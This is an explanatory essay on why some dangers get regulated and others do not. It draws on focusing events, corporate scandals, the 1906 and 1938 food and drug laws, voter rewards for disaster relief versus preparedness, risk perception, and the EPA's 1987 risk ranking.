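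Campaigners can sometimes make a complex issue simple. In Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), an interview with Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee, Culpepper describes how Senator Carl Levin did this when he investigated the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Levin's investigators searched some two million company emails and found staff calling a product they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". Most Americans did not understand the product but could understand the email. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. They disliked it as much as before, but they gave way within days because they did not want to defend Goldman on television.

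### How attention arrives and leaves

The economist Anthony Downs described the usual course of public attention in 1972, with pollution as his main example. For years, only experts and campaigners care about a problem. Then comes "alarmed discovery", when the public notices the problem and believes that a determined effort will solve it. People then realise what a solution would cost and who would pay. Interest declines, another problem takes over, and attention to the first settles at a lower level. Downs noted that agencies created at the height of interest usually survive the decline, so it matters whether they are set up before interest fades.

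John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984) explains why a burst of interest so often comes to nothing. Kingdon described three largely separate streams in government: problems that compete for attention, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. A law becomes possible during a short "window" when the three meet, and policy entrepreneurs have to join their solution to the problem before the window closes. Statistics and reports on existing programmes can bring a problem to notice, but Kingdon thought problems often need a push from a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event.

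Almost any striking event can fit that description after the fact, so Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. This last condition matters because officials and companies have no time to prepare their explanation. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will bring.

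COVID-19 fails this test, even though it killed millions of people and dominated the news. Experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over months, and it was not confined to one place. New diseases usually reach the political agenda through rising case counts, and DeLeo and colleagues doubt that the pandemic had taught governments much about handling similar hazards. A danger that builds up gradually can therefore be enormous without producing the sudden event that campaigners need.

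The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. School shootings are just as sudden, horrifying and public, yet they seldom change American law. Both sides of the gun debate are already organised, and each responds to a shooting by pressing its own account of the problem, so the extra attention reinforces the stalemate.

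### Corporate scandals

Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026) examines a different kind of shock, a company's wrongdoing that becomes public and stays in the news. They surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries over almost a decade, returning to the same people several times. In the later rounds, they gave some respondents real news stories about a scandal and compared their answers with those of people who had not read them. Readers became more favourable to regulating companies, quite consistently across countries and industries. This is good evidence that scandals change public opinion, but it can't show that legislators respond.

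Lee had expected stories about particular victims to work better than plain accounts of what a company did, but they made little difference. This is surprising given the research on identifiable victims. Perhaps people don't need to hear about a particular victim when a scandal already has a culprit, because anger motivates them as sympathy does in a charity appeal.

Culpepper and Lee begin with Olson's problem, that one angry voter has little reason to act, even though many people already distrust large companies. When a scandal dominates the news, voters and politicians learn that millions of people are angry. Someone still has to turn that anger into a law. In California, a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart was already collecting signatures for a referendum on privacy when the public learned in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken data on nearly 90 million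 Facebook users. Legislators expected his measure to win, so they passed a privacy law themselves. When companies began to weaken that law, he won a referendum in 2020 on a second measure, which legislators could strengthen but not weaken.

Corporate scandals can cross party lines because most voters do not connect a bank or an electronics company with a party. Republicans and Democrats defend their own politicians but feel no duty to defend Wells Fargo. Scandals stop crossing party lines when the parties have already taken sides on the subject. In 2015 reporters revealed that Exxon's own scientists had accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s, while the company later stressed uncertainty in its lobbying. In the experiments, British, French and German readers of this story wanted stricter climate rules and gave the issue more weight. American Democrats also wanted stricter rules,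 but Republicans' views did not change, and neither group gave the issue more weight.

A divisive executive can have the same effect. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed a fraud that members of both parties condemned. But he was known as a major Democratic donor, though he had also given to Republicans. Left-leaning media blamed FTX's collapse on a failure of regulation, right-leaning media blamed it on Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, and their audiences mostly agreed with them. More than 70% of survey respondents said they knew little about cryptocurrency, and a short test confirmed this. The case is close to Gormley's operating room, in which the public knows that something went wrong and relies on others to say how to fix it.

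Even when a scandal helps defeat organised opposition, its effect fades. In *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper told Gultasli that scandals are "temporary punctuations" in a system that business usually dominates. Dodd-Frank exempted the smallest banks from the start, and in 2018 the government exempted more, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

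### The food and drug laws of 1906 and 1938

Culpepper's favourite historical case is American meat regulation. He says Congress considered around 200 proposals to improve food hygiene between 1880 and 1900, and all failed. In 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meatpacking plants. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators, who confirmed that hygiene was bad, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2020). That June Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drugs Act.

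The book was not the only reason the Meat Inspection Act passed, despite the striking timing. The Nation denies that the book caused the act, and points to earlier bills, studies of tainted food and a president who already wanted to curb big business. European buyers were refusing American meat, so exporters had their own reason to want credible inspection. In Law and Libecap's account, some producers wanted the food and drugs law, which suggests that it was not simply a victory of the public over industry. Culpepper overstates the episode's effect by crediting it with creating the FDA. The 1906 food and drugs law gave limited powers to a bureau in the Department of Agriculture, as Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* notes, and the FDA later grew out of that bureau.

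In the autumn of 1937, an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as an elixir. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product. The following June, Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the first federal law to require companies to test drugs before selling them.

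Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, used this Act to examine what they call a commonplace among scholars, that new regulation follows tragedy. In the usual version, a dramatic event exposes the harm an unrestrained market can do, the public protests and elected officials respond. This account is the main rival to capture theory as an explanation of where regulation comes from.

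Congress was holding hearings on a replacement for the 1906 law by December 1933, nearly four years before the poisoning, and held more in 1934 and 1935. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the Act, describes a five-year battle between interest groups. Journalists, consumer organisations and the FDA campaigned for a new law throughout. The poisoning therefore cannot explain why there was a bill, who supported it or most of what it contained. It may explain why the bill passed when it did, although the bill had survived so much bargaining that it might have passed anyway.

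The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster probably explains the Act's requirement to test drugs before sale better than it explains the whole Act. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* lists what reformers wanted in the early 1930s: food standards, a ban on false medical claims, control of cosmetics, medical devices and advertising, and a clear right to inspect factories. The list does not include testing drugs before sale. The disaster suggested that remedy, which became the basis of the FDA's later power to keep drugs off the market. In Kingdon's terms, the reformers had a solution ready, and the disaster opened a policy window and added testing to that solution.

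### Disasters that changed nothing

Both laws are famous because they passed, which is a problem for any theory built on such cases. Suppose a country has 200 disasters in twenty years and passes ten safety laws, nine of them soon after a disaster. Then 90% of the laws followed a disaster, but fewer than 5% of the disasters led to a law. Only the second figure helps a campaigner predict whether the next disaster will lead to a law.

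Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including events that did not lead to policy change. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters set off no great mobilisation, and that a single event seldom opens a window for policy change by itself. Windows more often open after several events have revealed the same weakness, sometimes in neighbouring places. Some of the laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes, so counting laws would exaggerate the effect.

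Lee makes a similar concession about scandals, telling Grossmann that if researchers pooled every corporate scandal, the average effect might be small and not clearly positive. He and Culpepper chose to study what scandals can do under good conditions. That is a reasonable question, but their successful cases can't be used to estimate how likely a scandal is to succeed.

Strong support for a law can also create some of the public attention, because officials and campaigners who are already pushing for the law have good reason to publicise an event that helps them. Roosevelt's investigators, for example, helped to make the meat scandal as big as it was.

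Some strict laws also pass without one particular disaster to prompt them. In 1986 Congress required schools to deal with asbestos, a building material that can cause cancer. *Four Pathways of Power* (2002) describes how the bill passed both houses unanimously, because it seemed to save schoolchildren from a deadly danger and few legislators or lobbyists dared to oppose it in public. The science was incomplete, and the law cost school districts billions of dollars.

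## Do voters reward politicians for disasters that did not happen?

Disasters sometimes lead legislators to act because voters are paying attention. A politician who acts beforehand gets credit only if voters notice that nothing happened and know why. American spending on natural disasters can be used to test whether voters give that credit, because the federal government pays both to prevent damage and to repair it, and records its spending by county.

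Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared these records with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They counted money spent after a disaster as relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and money spent beforehand as preparedness, such as funding for flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. For each election, they added up the previous three years of spending. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed nationwide swings, to test whether the president's party did better than usual where its government had spent more than usual.

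Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward anywhere near as large as the one for relief.

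Federal spending matched what voters rewarded. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief rose from $5 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from $1.41 a person to $0.53, excluding firefighter grants that were mostly a response to terrorism. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also received more relief, but not more preparedness money.

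### What a dollar of preparedness is worth

Voters' indifference to preparedness matters because preparedness reduces disaster damage. Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on preparedness over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the extra $6.7 million in spending saved $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per extra dollar, in one term.

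Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, savings of $7.37 a term are worth about $5.00 in the first term, $3.40 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, for a total of roughly $15.

The $15 is an average over past projects. If the government did the most urgent work first, the next dollar would save less. The estimate is also imprecise, and the study's margin of error implies a range from about $3 to $27. But even $3 would be a good return, so the voters gave their presidents no credit for something that benefited them.

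### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra proposed five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore preparedness, and tested most of them.

| Reason | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefits | Relief often comes as a payment to one household, while a levee protects everyone | Partial support: voters rewarded payments to individuals, but not shared relief such as debris removal |
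| Low visibility | Voters and reporters notice rescues more than maintenance | Larger projects won no more votes than small ones, but the study had no measure of news coverage |
| Misplaced credit | The benefit may arrive after the president has left office | Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either |
| No comparison | Nobody can see the damage that would have happened | No direct test |
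| Shortsightedness | Voters care most about immediate benefits | Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years |

The shortsightedness test shows that voters do not forget early spending, but they may still care little about a flood ten years away. The evidence on collective benefits is also incomplete because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward a grant to strengthen their own roof.

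Two explanations remain, visibility and the missing comparison, and some cases suggest that visibility matters. After the attacks of September 2001, the government invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger sees. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

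A disaster can draw voters' attention to preparedness for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood defences, although most of the work was far from where many of them lived. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked hurricane protection as their main concern. The later question was narrower, but that can't explain all of such a large drop.

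### Why a sensible voter might distrust prevention

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume myopia. In their mathematical model, fully rational voters know that politicians spend less on prevention than voters would benefit from, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

Voters in the model can see how much the government spends on prevention, whether a disaster strikes, and how much relief follows. They do not know how likely the disaster was or whether a politician is sincere or self-serving. A self-serving politician gains personally from prevention spending, perhaps through contracts for friends, and so will build a dam whether or not the town needs one.

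Suppose that 80 of every 100 mayors are sincere and 20 are self-serving, and that 30% of towns need a dam. Sincere mayors build a dam only where one is needed, so they build 24. All 20 self-serving mayors build one. Of the 44 mayors who built a dam, 20 are self-serving, or 45%. An unknown challenger has only a 20% chance of being self-serving, so a voter who sees a new dam does better to vote for the challenger.

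About 30 of the 44 dams are worth having. The 24 sincere mayors built where there was a need, and about six of the self-serving mayors did so by luck. A voter can be glad to have the dam and still have good reason to vote out the mayor who built it.

Sincere mayors who want to stay in office will foresee voters' suspicion and leave some necessary dams unbuilt. The suspicion then grows, because a larger share of the mayors who still build are self-serving. Self-serving mayors who value their jobs will hold back too. Prevention spending ends up too low, and voters keep re-electing mayors who underspend because those mayors have shown no sign of bad motives. Any mayor who spent more would lose votes, even among people who want more prevention. Relief spending arouses less suspicion because everyone can see the flood.

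Experiments support parts of this account. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline had some players contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster, while a leader who knew the true cost could exaggerate it. Players trusted the leader less and gave less when the leader could keep the excess. People can therefore tell when an institution rewards exaggeration, and stricter controls on who profits from prevention might make voters more willing to pay for it.

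Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, surveyed people in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. He asked them to choose between imaginary parliamentary candidates whose policies he varied at random. They rewarded efforts at relief more than efforts at preparedness, but when he told them that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. He found no sign that fear of corruption explained their low expectations of preparedness. Gailmard and Patty may therefore be right that uncertainty stops voters rewarding prevention but wrong about its source, since these voters seem to have doubted that preparedness would work.

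### What voters say when someone asks

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (*Journal of Politics*, 2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short reject the idea that voters undervalue prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and did not ask people what they wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using quotas and weights to match the population because the samples were not random.

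Researchers reminded survey respondents that higher spending might mean higher taxes, then asked whether government should put prevention or relief first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. After respondents read arguments for both priorities, their support averaged 0.72 for putting prevention first and 0.55 for putting relief first, on a scale from 0 to 1.

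Survey respondents sometimes give the answer that sounds responsible. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning prevention. About 30% brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33% who mentioned relief.

Respondents also judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had refused to spend more in order to avoid the tax rises and cuts. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. It increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

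Real ballots give some support to these answers. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of them to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82% of those 11, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put on general election ballots. One more defeat would have put the rate below 75%, so it is fair to conclude that disaster preparation does about as well as other proposals. Two weeks before the vote on California's 2006 flood measure, a poll found 59.6% in favour among those with an opinion, close to the actual result.

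However, deciding on a ballot measure is easier for voters than rewarding a politician for preventing a disaster. They can see the proposal and its cost, and they don't have to remember who built a levee, judge that person's motives or weigh the levee against other reasons to vote.

### The same numbers read two ways

This disagreement is partly about what counts as support. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half and try to explain opposition to long-term investment, while Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of mass support.

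Actual federal spending makes the second reading more convincing. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received around 3% of the total. The public would give preparedness 48%, so public preferences are not what keeps its share near 3%.

Voters responded to evidence that prevention works. One group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and then allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than people who had not read it. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference, which suggests that experience alone does not teach voters the value of prevention.

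*Preferences for Prevention* (2023) found a related bias in an experiment with real payments: people assume that expensive problems have expensive solutions. Voters may therefore doubt that a cheap measure would work against an enormous disaster.

### Politicians who misread their voters

If voters want prevention, politicians could win votes by offering it, yet surprisingly few do. To find out why, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. They found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' summary, respondents who learned what their state spent wanted it to spend about six times as much on each.

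Legislators, however, believed that voters cared more about relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of the study, legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted but remained more willing to spend on relief. A legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicise it, and voters cannot reward prevention they never hear about, so each election can reinforce the legislator's mistaken belief.

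Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers behind the Gilens study, thinks officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention. His advice is sound only for officials who can make voters notice the investment. Gilens and colleagues say that voters prefer prevention to relief "at least when they are equally observable and salient", but prevention and relief are seldom equally visible in real elections.

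### Do the findings conflict?

Voters may want prevention but not know what an incumbent has done about it, so Healy and Malhotra's data do not require their conclusion that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Preparedness spending, again leaving out the firefighter grants, was at most $1.59 a person in any three-year period they studied, and few people would notice that. Gilens and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents exactly what each governor had done.

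They also removed some of the doubt about whether prevention works. Their survey described it as spending beforehand "to prevent a future disaster", which seems to imply that it will succeed. Voters in Malawi also valued prevention highly once they knew it had worked. Real voters have to judge whether a project was necessary, whether it will hold, and whether the politician had honest reasons for it.

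The most plausible way to reconcile these results, though it isn't proven, is that voters want prevention in principle but rarely hear about it and can rarely tell whether it worked. The imaginary governors had no opponents to call the spending wasteful, and a survey draws attention to whatever it asks about. Healy and Malhotra could not measure publicity. Project Impact is the closest thing to a test in a real election, but the evidence from it is weak.

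Disaster prevention depends on more than voters' gratitude. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for natural hazards when leaders are motivated and the state is capable.

### A catastrophe in one term out of 250

Floods happen often enough to give voters some experience to learn from. In 95% of the cases Healy and Malhotra studied, a county had suffered an event causing at least $50,000 of damage in the three years before the election. Voters have almost no such experience with rare catastrophes.

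Suppose a danger has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. A president who halves the risk prevents 500 expected deaths a year, or 2,000 over a four-year term, and raises the chance that the term passes without the catastrophe from 99.6% to 99.8%.

A voter might initially think the president is equally likely to have halved the risk of a catastrophe or done nothing. After a quiet term, a rational voter would put the chance that the president had acted at 50.05%, because quiet terms are almost as common under a president who did nothing. If the catastrophe happened, the same voter would put the chance at 33%, because a catastrophe is twice as likely when nobody has reduced the risk. A president who did halve the risk would therefore get almost no credit after a quiet term, but much of the blame if the catastrophe happened anyway.

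Voters can rationally blame politicians for the damage from a disaster that no politician could prevent. *Learning About Voter Rationality*, a formal analysis of elections, gives the example of a hurricane. The damage depends on maintenance and emergency planning, so voters can learn something from it about the quality of the government.

Fear of blame gives politicians little reason to prevent a disaster this rare. Even if the catastrophe would certainly end the president's career, halving the risk improves the chance of re-election by only 0.2 percentage points. A new tax that lowers that chance by half a point would therefore hurt the president more than it helps. If no disaster happens, voters may also conclude that the tax was unnecessary. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) analyses this dilemma, in which a politician loses office if disaster strikes but may also lose votes for averting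 it.

Suppose instead that a faulty product kills 1,000 people every year. The expected deaths are the same, but every presidential term has about 4,000 identifiable victims, whose families can organise. If a rule halves the deaths, the official count falls by about 500 in the first full year, and the president can quote that figure in the next campaign. Gratitude may fade once the deaths become rare, as support for vaccines has, but voters can still compare the number of deaths before and after the rule.

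Voters might never have enough evidence to tell whether a politician reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the risk is about 0.1% a year, the chance that nothing happens over a hundred years and 25 presidential elections is about 90% if nobody reduces the risk and 95% if someone halves it.

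## Which risks do these theories say will be regulated?

Together, the theories of visibility, organisation, attention and credit support five predictions about which dangers will get binding rules. A binding rule is one that a government can enforce with penalties, unlike a guideline or a company's promise.

1. Binding rules are likelier when people can name the victims and trace the harm to a particular firm.
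2. When a harm is slow and scattered and its producers are organised, the rules that pass are ones the producers can live with.
3. Rules come in bursts after focusing events, and they fit the last event better than the largest remaining risk.
4. A measure that works loses support as people forget the harm it prevents.
5. A rare catastrophe without precedent gets little binding regulation unless an organised group, a policy entrepreneur or an official body takes up the cause.

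Prediction 1 relies on bereaved families having enough at stake to organise and a firm to pursue. Prediction 2 combines Olson's reasoning with Peltzman's model of compromise. Prediction 3 comes from Kingdon and Birkland, and prediction 4 extends Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters gave presidents no credit for preparedness. Prediction 5 follows from some disasters being so rare that voters cannot tell whether anyone reduced the risk.

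Predictions 2 and 5 need tightening, because as stated no outcome could contradict them. An industry survives almost every rule, so anyone testing prediction 2 has to decide beforehand what the producers could not tolerate. One workable test is whether their main products are still on sale ten years after scientists published good evidence of harm. Prediction 5 is hard to contradict because nearly every law has a sponsor of some kind. A fair test would name the sponsor before the law passes and also count the causes that had sponsors but failed.

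### Dread and the spread of alarm

Public fear of a hazard does not closely follow the number of deaths it causes. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales such as how well science understands the danger and how freely people choose to face it. The ratings fell into two main clusters, one of which Slovic called dread. Hazards that score high on dread seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and often burden people who get little of the benefit. Hazards that score high on the other cluster seem new, invisible or slow to act. Dread better predicted how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

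Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, concluded that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow the statistics instead. By contrast, Frederick Allen, then an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) that many experts had come to accept that it is rational to look beyond probabilities, for example at whether people chose a risk and whether its burden is fair. The two disagree about what the law should do, but both accept that public demand for rules depends on much more than the number of deaths.

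Fear also spreads from person to person. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Suppose a few residents say that a local chemical is dangerous. Neighbours who know nothing about it treat the warning as evidence and repeat it, so the next person hears it from more people (an informational cascade). Others doubt the warning but repeat it or keep quiet because they want their neighbours' approval (a reputational cascade). The two processes reinforce each other in what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, and every repetition makes the danger easier to recall.

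Small differences can decide whether a cascade happens. In a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, part of the literature Kuran and Sunstein build on, people join in once enough others have. Suppose 100 residents live near a factory. One protests on their own, one joins after seeing a single protester, another after seeing two, and so on up to a resident who needs to see 99. All 100 end up protesting. But if the resident who needed to see one protester instead needs to see two, nobody joins the first protester. A pollster could hardly tell the two groups apart, even though everyone protests in one and only one person protests in the other. Prediction 3 therefore covers the timing and content of rules, but not which disaster will set off the next burst.

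Some people try to start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and find them in companies as well as in campaign groups. Corporations publicise enormous damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits, and environmental groups point to Chernobyl and to Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on and around a chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein list Love Canal among their cases of costly error, but they also think such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems the public had long ignored. A cascade is therefore evidence that a danger has public attention, and the size of the danger has to be established separately.

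### How much does a named victim matter?

The identified-victim effect is much weaker in the laboratory than its fame suggests. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. If half of all people gave, that would mean roughly 52.5 givers in every hundred when the victim was identified and 47.5 when not. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, or when researchers used details such as a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need.

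Even that may overstate the effect. Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as a failed replication, with an estimated effect of zero and an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. After correcting the earlier pool of studies for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, Maier's team estimated an average correlation of 0.002.

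A related finding has held up better. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows.

The basis for prediction 1 is that a named victim has relatives who can testify, sue and keep calling a legislator's office for ten years, while statistical victims have nobody to do this. The prediction doesn't depend on strangers feeling more sympathy for a named child, which would be a weak basis for it. In Culpepper and Lee's experiments, stories about particular victims added little to plain accounts of a company's wrongdoing, so being able to trace a harm to a company probably matters more than being able to picture the victim.

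### Catastrophes that nobody remembers

In the tragedy of the commons, a shared pasture can be ruined because each farmer gains by grazing one more cow. Communities sometimes solve this problem because they see the grass disappearing and learn. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different problem, the neglect of catastrophes so rare that nobody can learn from them, and gives three causes.

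The unavailability heuristic is the reverse of the availability heuristic, so people treat something that has never happened as unlikely because they can't recall an example of it. Mass numbing means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even shrink as the number rises, as in the experiments on helping groups.

Underdeterrence occurs when the possible harm is so large that penalties can't give a company enough reason to prevent it. If a company worth $50 billion sells a product with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A company that cared only about its own money would spend at most $50 million to remove the danger, which is one two-hundredth of the expected damage. The company would spend even less if the catastrophe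 would also destroy the courts that could make it pay.

The public tends to worry more than experts about dangers that people have lived through, but Wiener expects the reverse for unprecedented catastrophes. He argues that the best reason to act in advance against them is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

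This is compatible with Slovic's work, which implies that a disaster that could kill millions should score very high on dread. People may dread the disaster whenever someone raises it but hardly ever think of it otherwise, so its salience stays low. This is why prediction 5 gives such weight to a sponsor who keeps raising the subject when no event draws attention to it.

### The EPA's ranking of 1987

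Testing these theories requires a list of many risks, including neglected ones. The EPA published such a list in February 1987, and *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how it was made. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. Separate groups ranked the problems for cancer, other harm to health, damage to nature, and damage to property and other economic interests. They did not try to combine the four rankings. The data were worse than the experts had hoped, so they relied heavily on judgement, but they ended up confident in the broad order.

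Allen compared the results with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 that ranked 15 environmental risks by public concern, and Morgenstern compared them with the agency's effort.

| Problem | EPA experts' view of the risk | Public concern (rank out of 15) | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | 1 | High |
| Pesticide residues on food | High | 7 | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 | Low |
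| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Global warming | High for nature and property, low for health | 15 | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". Prediction 1 fits this pattern well. A leaking dump has an owner, neighbours and rusting drums that can be photographed, while indoor air pollution has no obvious culprit and comes from products people like. Allen stressed the role of a "scapegoat", meaning someone to blame. Global warming, in last place, had causes everywhere and consequences far in the future, and experts worried about it far more than the public did, as Wiener's account would predict.

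The public's concern about waste also looks like the product of a cascade. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought there was toxic waste close enough to their homes to threaten their health. In 1980, soon after Love Canal became national news, Congress passed the Superfund law, which pays for cleaning up old dumps. Seven years later, the agency was still spending heavily on the kind of danger that had made those headlines, as prediction 3 describes.

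Some problems don't fit these theories. Chemical plant accidents ranked third among the public's concerns, yet Morgenstern listed them among the problems that received little effort. Outdoor air pollution comes from powerful industries and spreads its harm across many people, but Congress still passed strict laws against it, perhaps because anyone could see the soot in 1970, which made up for the lack of a named victim.

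The ranking is also a rougher test than the table suggests. The experts judged the risk that remained under existing controls, so industrial water pollution, for example, could look small because the agency was already working hard on it. Morgenstern doubted that this explained the waste sites, where risks looked low even though little had been done about them. Consumer products were mainly another agency's job, and the EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air, so its low effort on both is weak evidence about public pressure. The experts also did not consider how much it would cost to reduce each risk, although a sensible agency might neglect a large danger it can do little about.

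Government priorities could also influence public opinion, since people may worry about whatever their government treats as urgent. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the mismatch partly on the law. The EPA worked under about a dozen statutes with different standards, so it had little freedom to move money from small risks to large ones.

### The price of a year of life

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and her co-authors collected estimates for 587 American measures and calculated what each cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost. The median cost was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

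The gap between agencies was wider still. Dini's *Cost-effectiveness of Life-saving Interventions* reproduces the median cost per year of life saved for each agency's proposed regulations: $23,000 at the Federal Aviation Administration, $68,000 at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, $78,000 at the road safety agency, $88,000 at the workplace safety agency and $7.6 million at the EPA. The median EPA proposal would cost about 330 times as much per year of life saved as the median aviation proposal.

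Dread alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. Toxic chemicals can cause cancer in people who never agreed to the risk, but people dread plane crashes too, and the aviation agency had the cheapest proposals of all. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA in 1987, gave another explanation in EPA Journal: the last five per cent of pollution is usually the hardest and most expensive to remove. A Swedish study that Dini describes found costs broadly similar to the American ones, except that controlling toxic substances was much cheaper in Sweden. Something about American law, or the measures American analysts chose to study, must explain part of the gap.

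The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling thinks the choice of measures explains a great deal. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she traced the toxin controls back to the original studies. Nine of the ten most expensive measures on the list were toxin controls, and no agency had put any of the nine into effect. The most expensive, a limit on chloroform from paper mills listed at $99 billion per year of life saved, was never even proposed.

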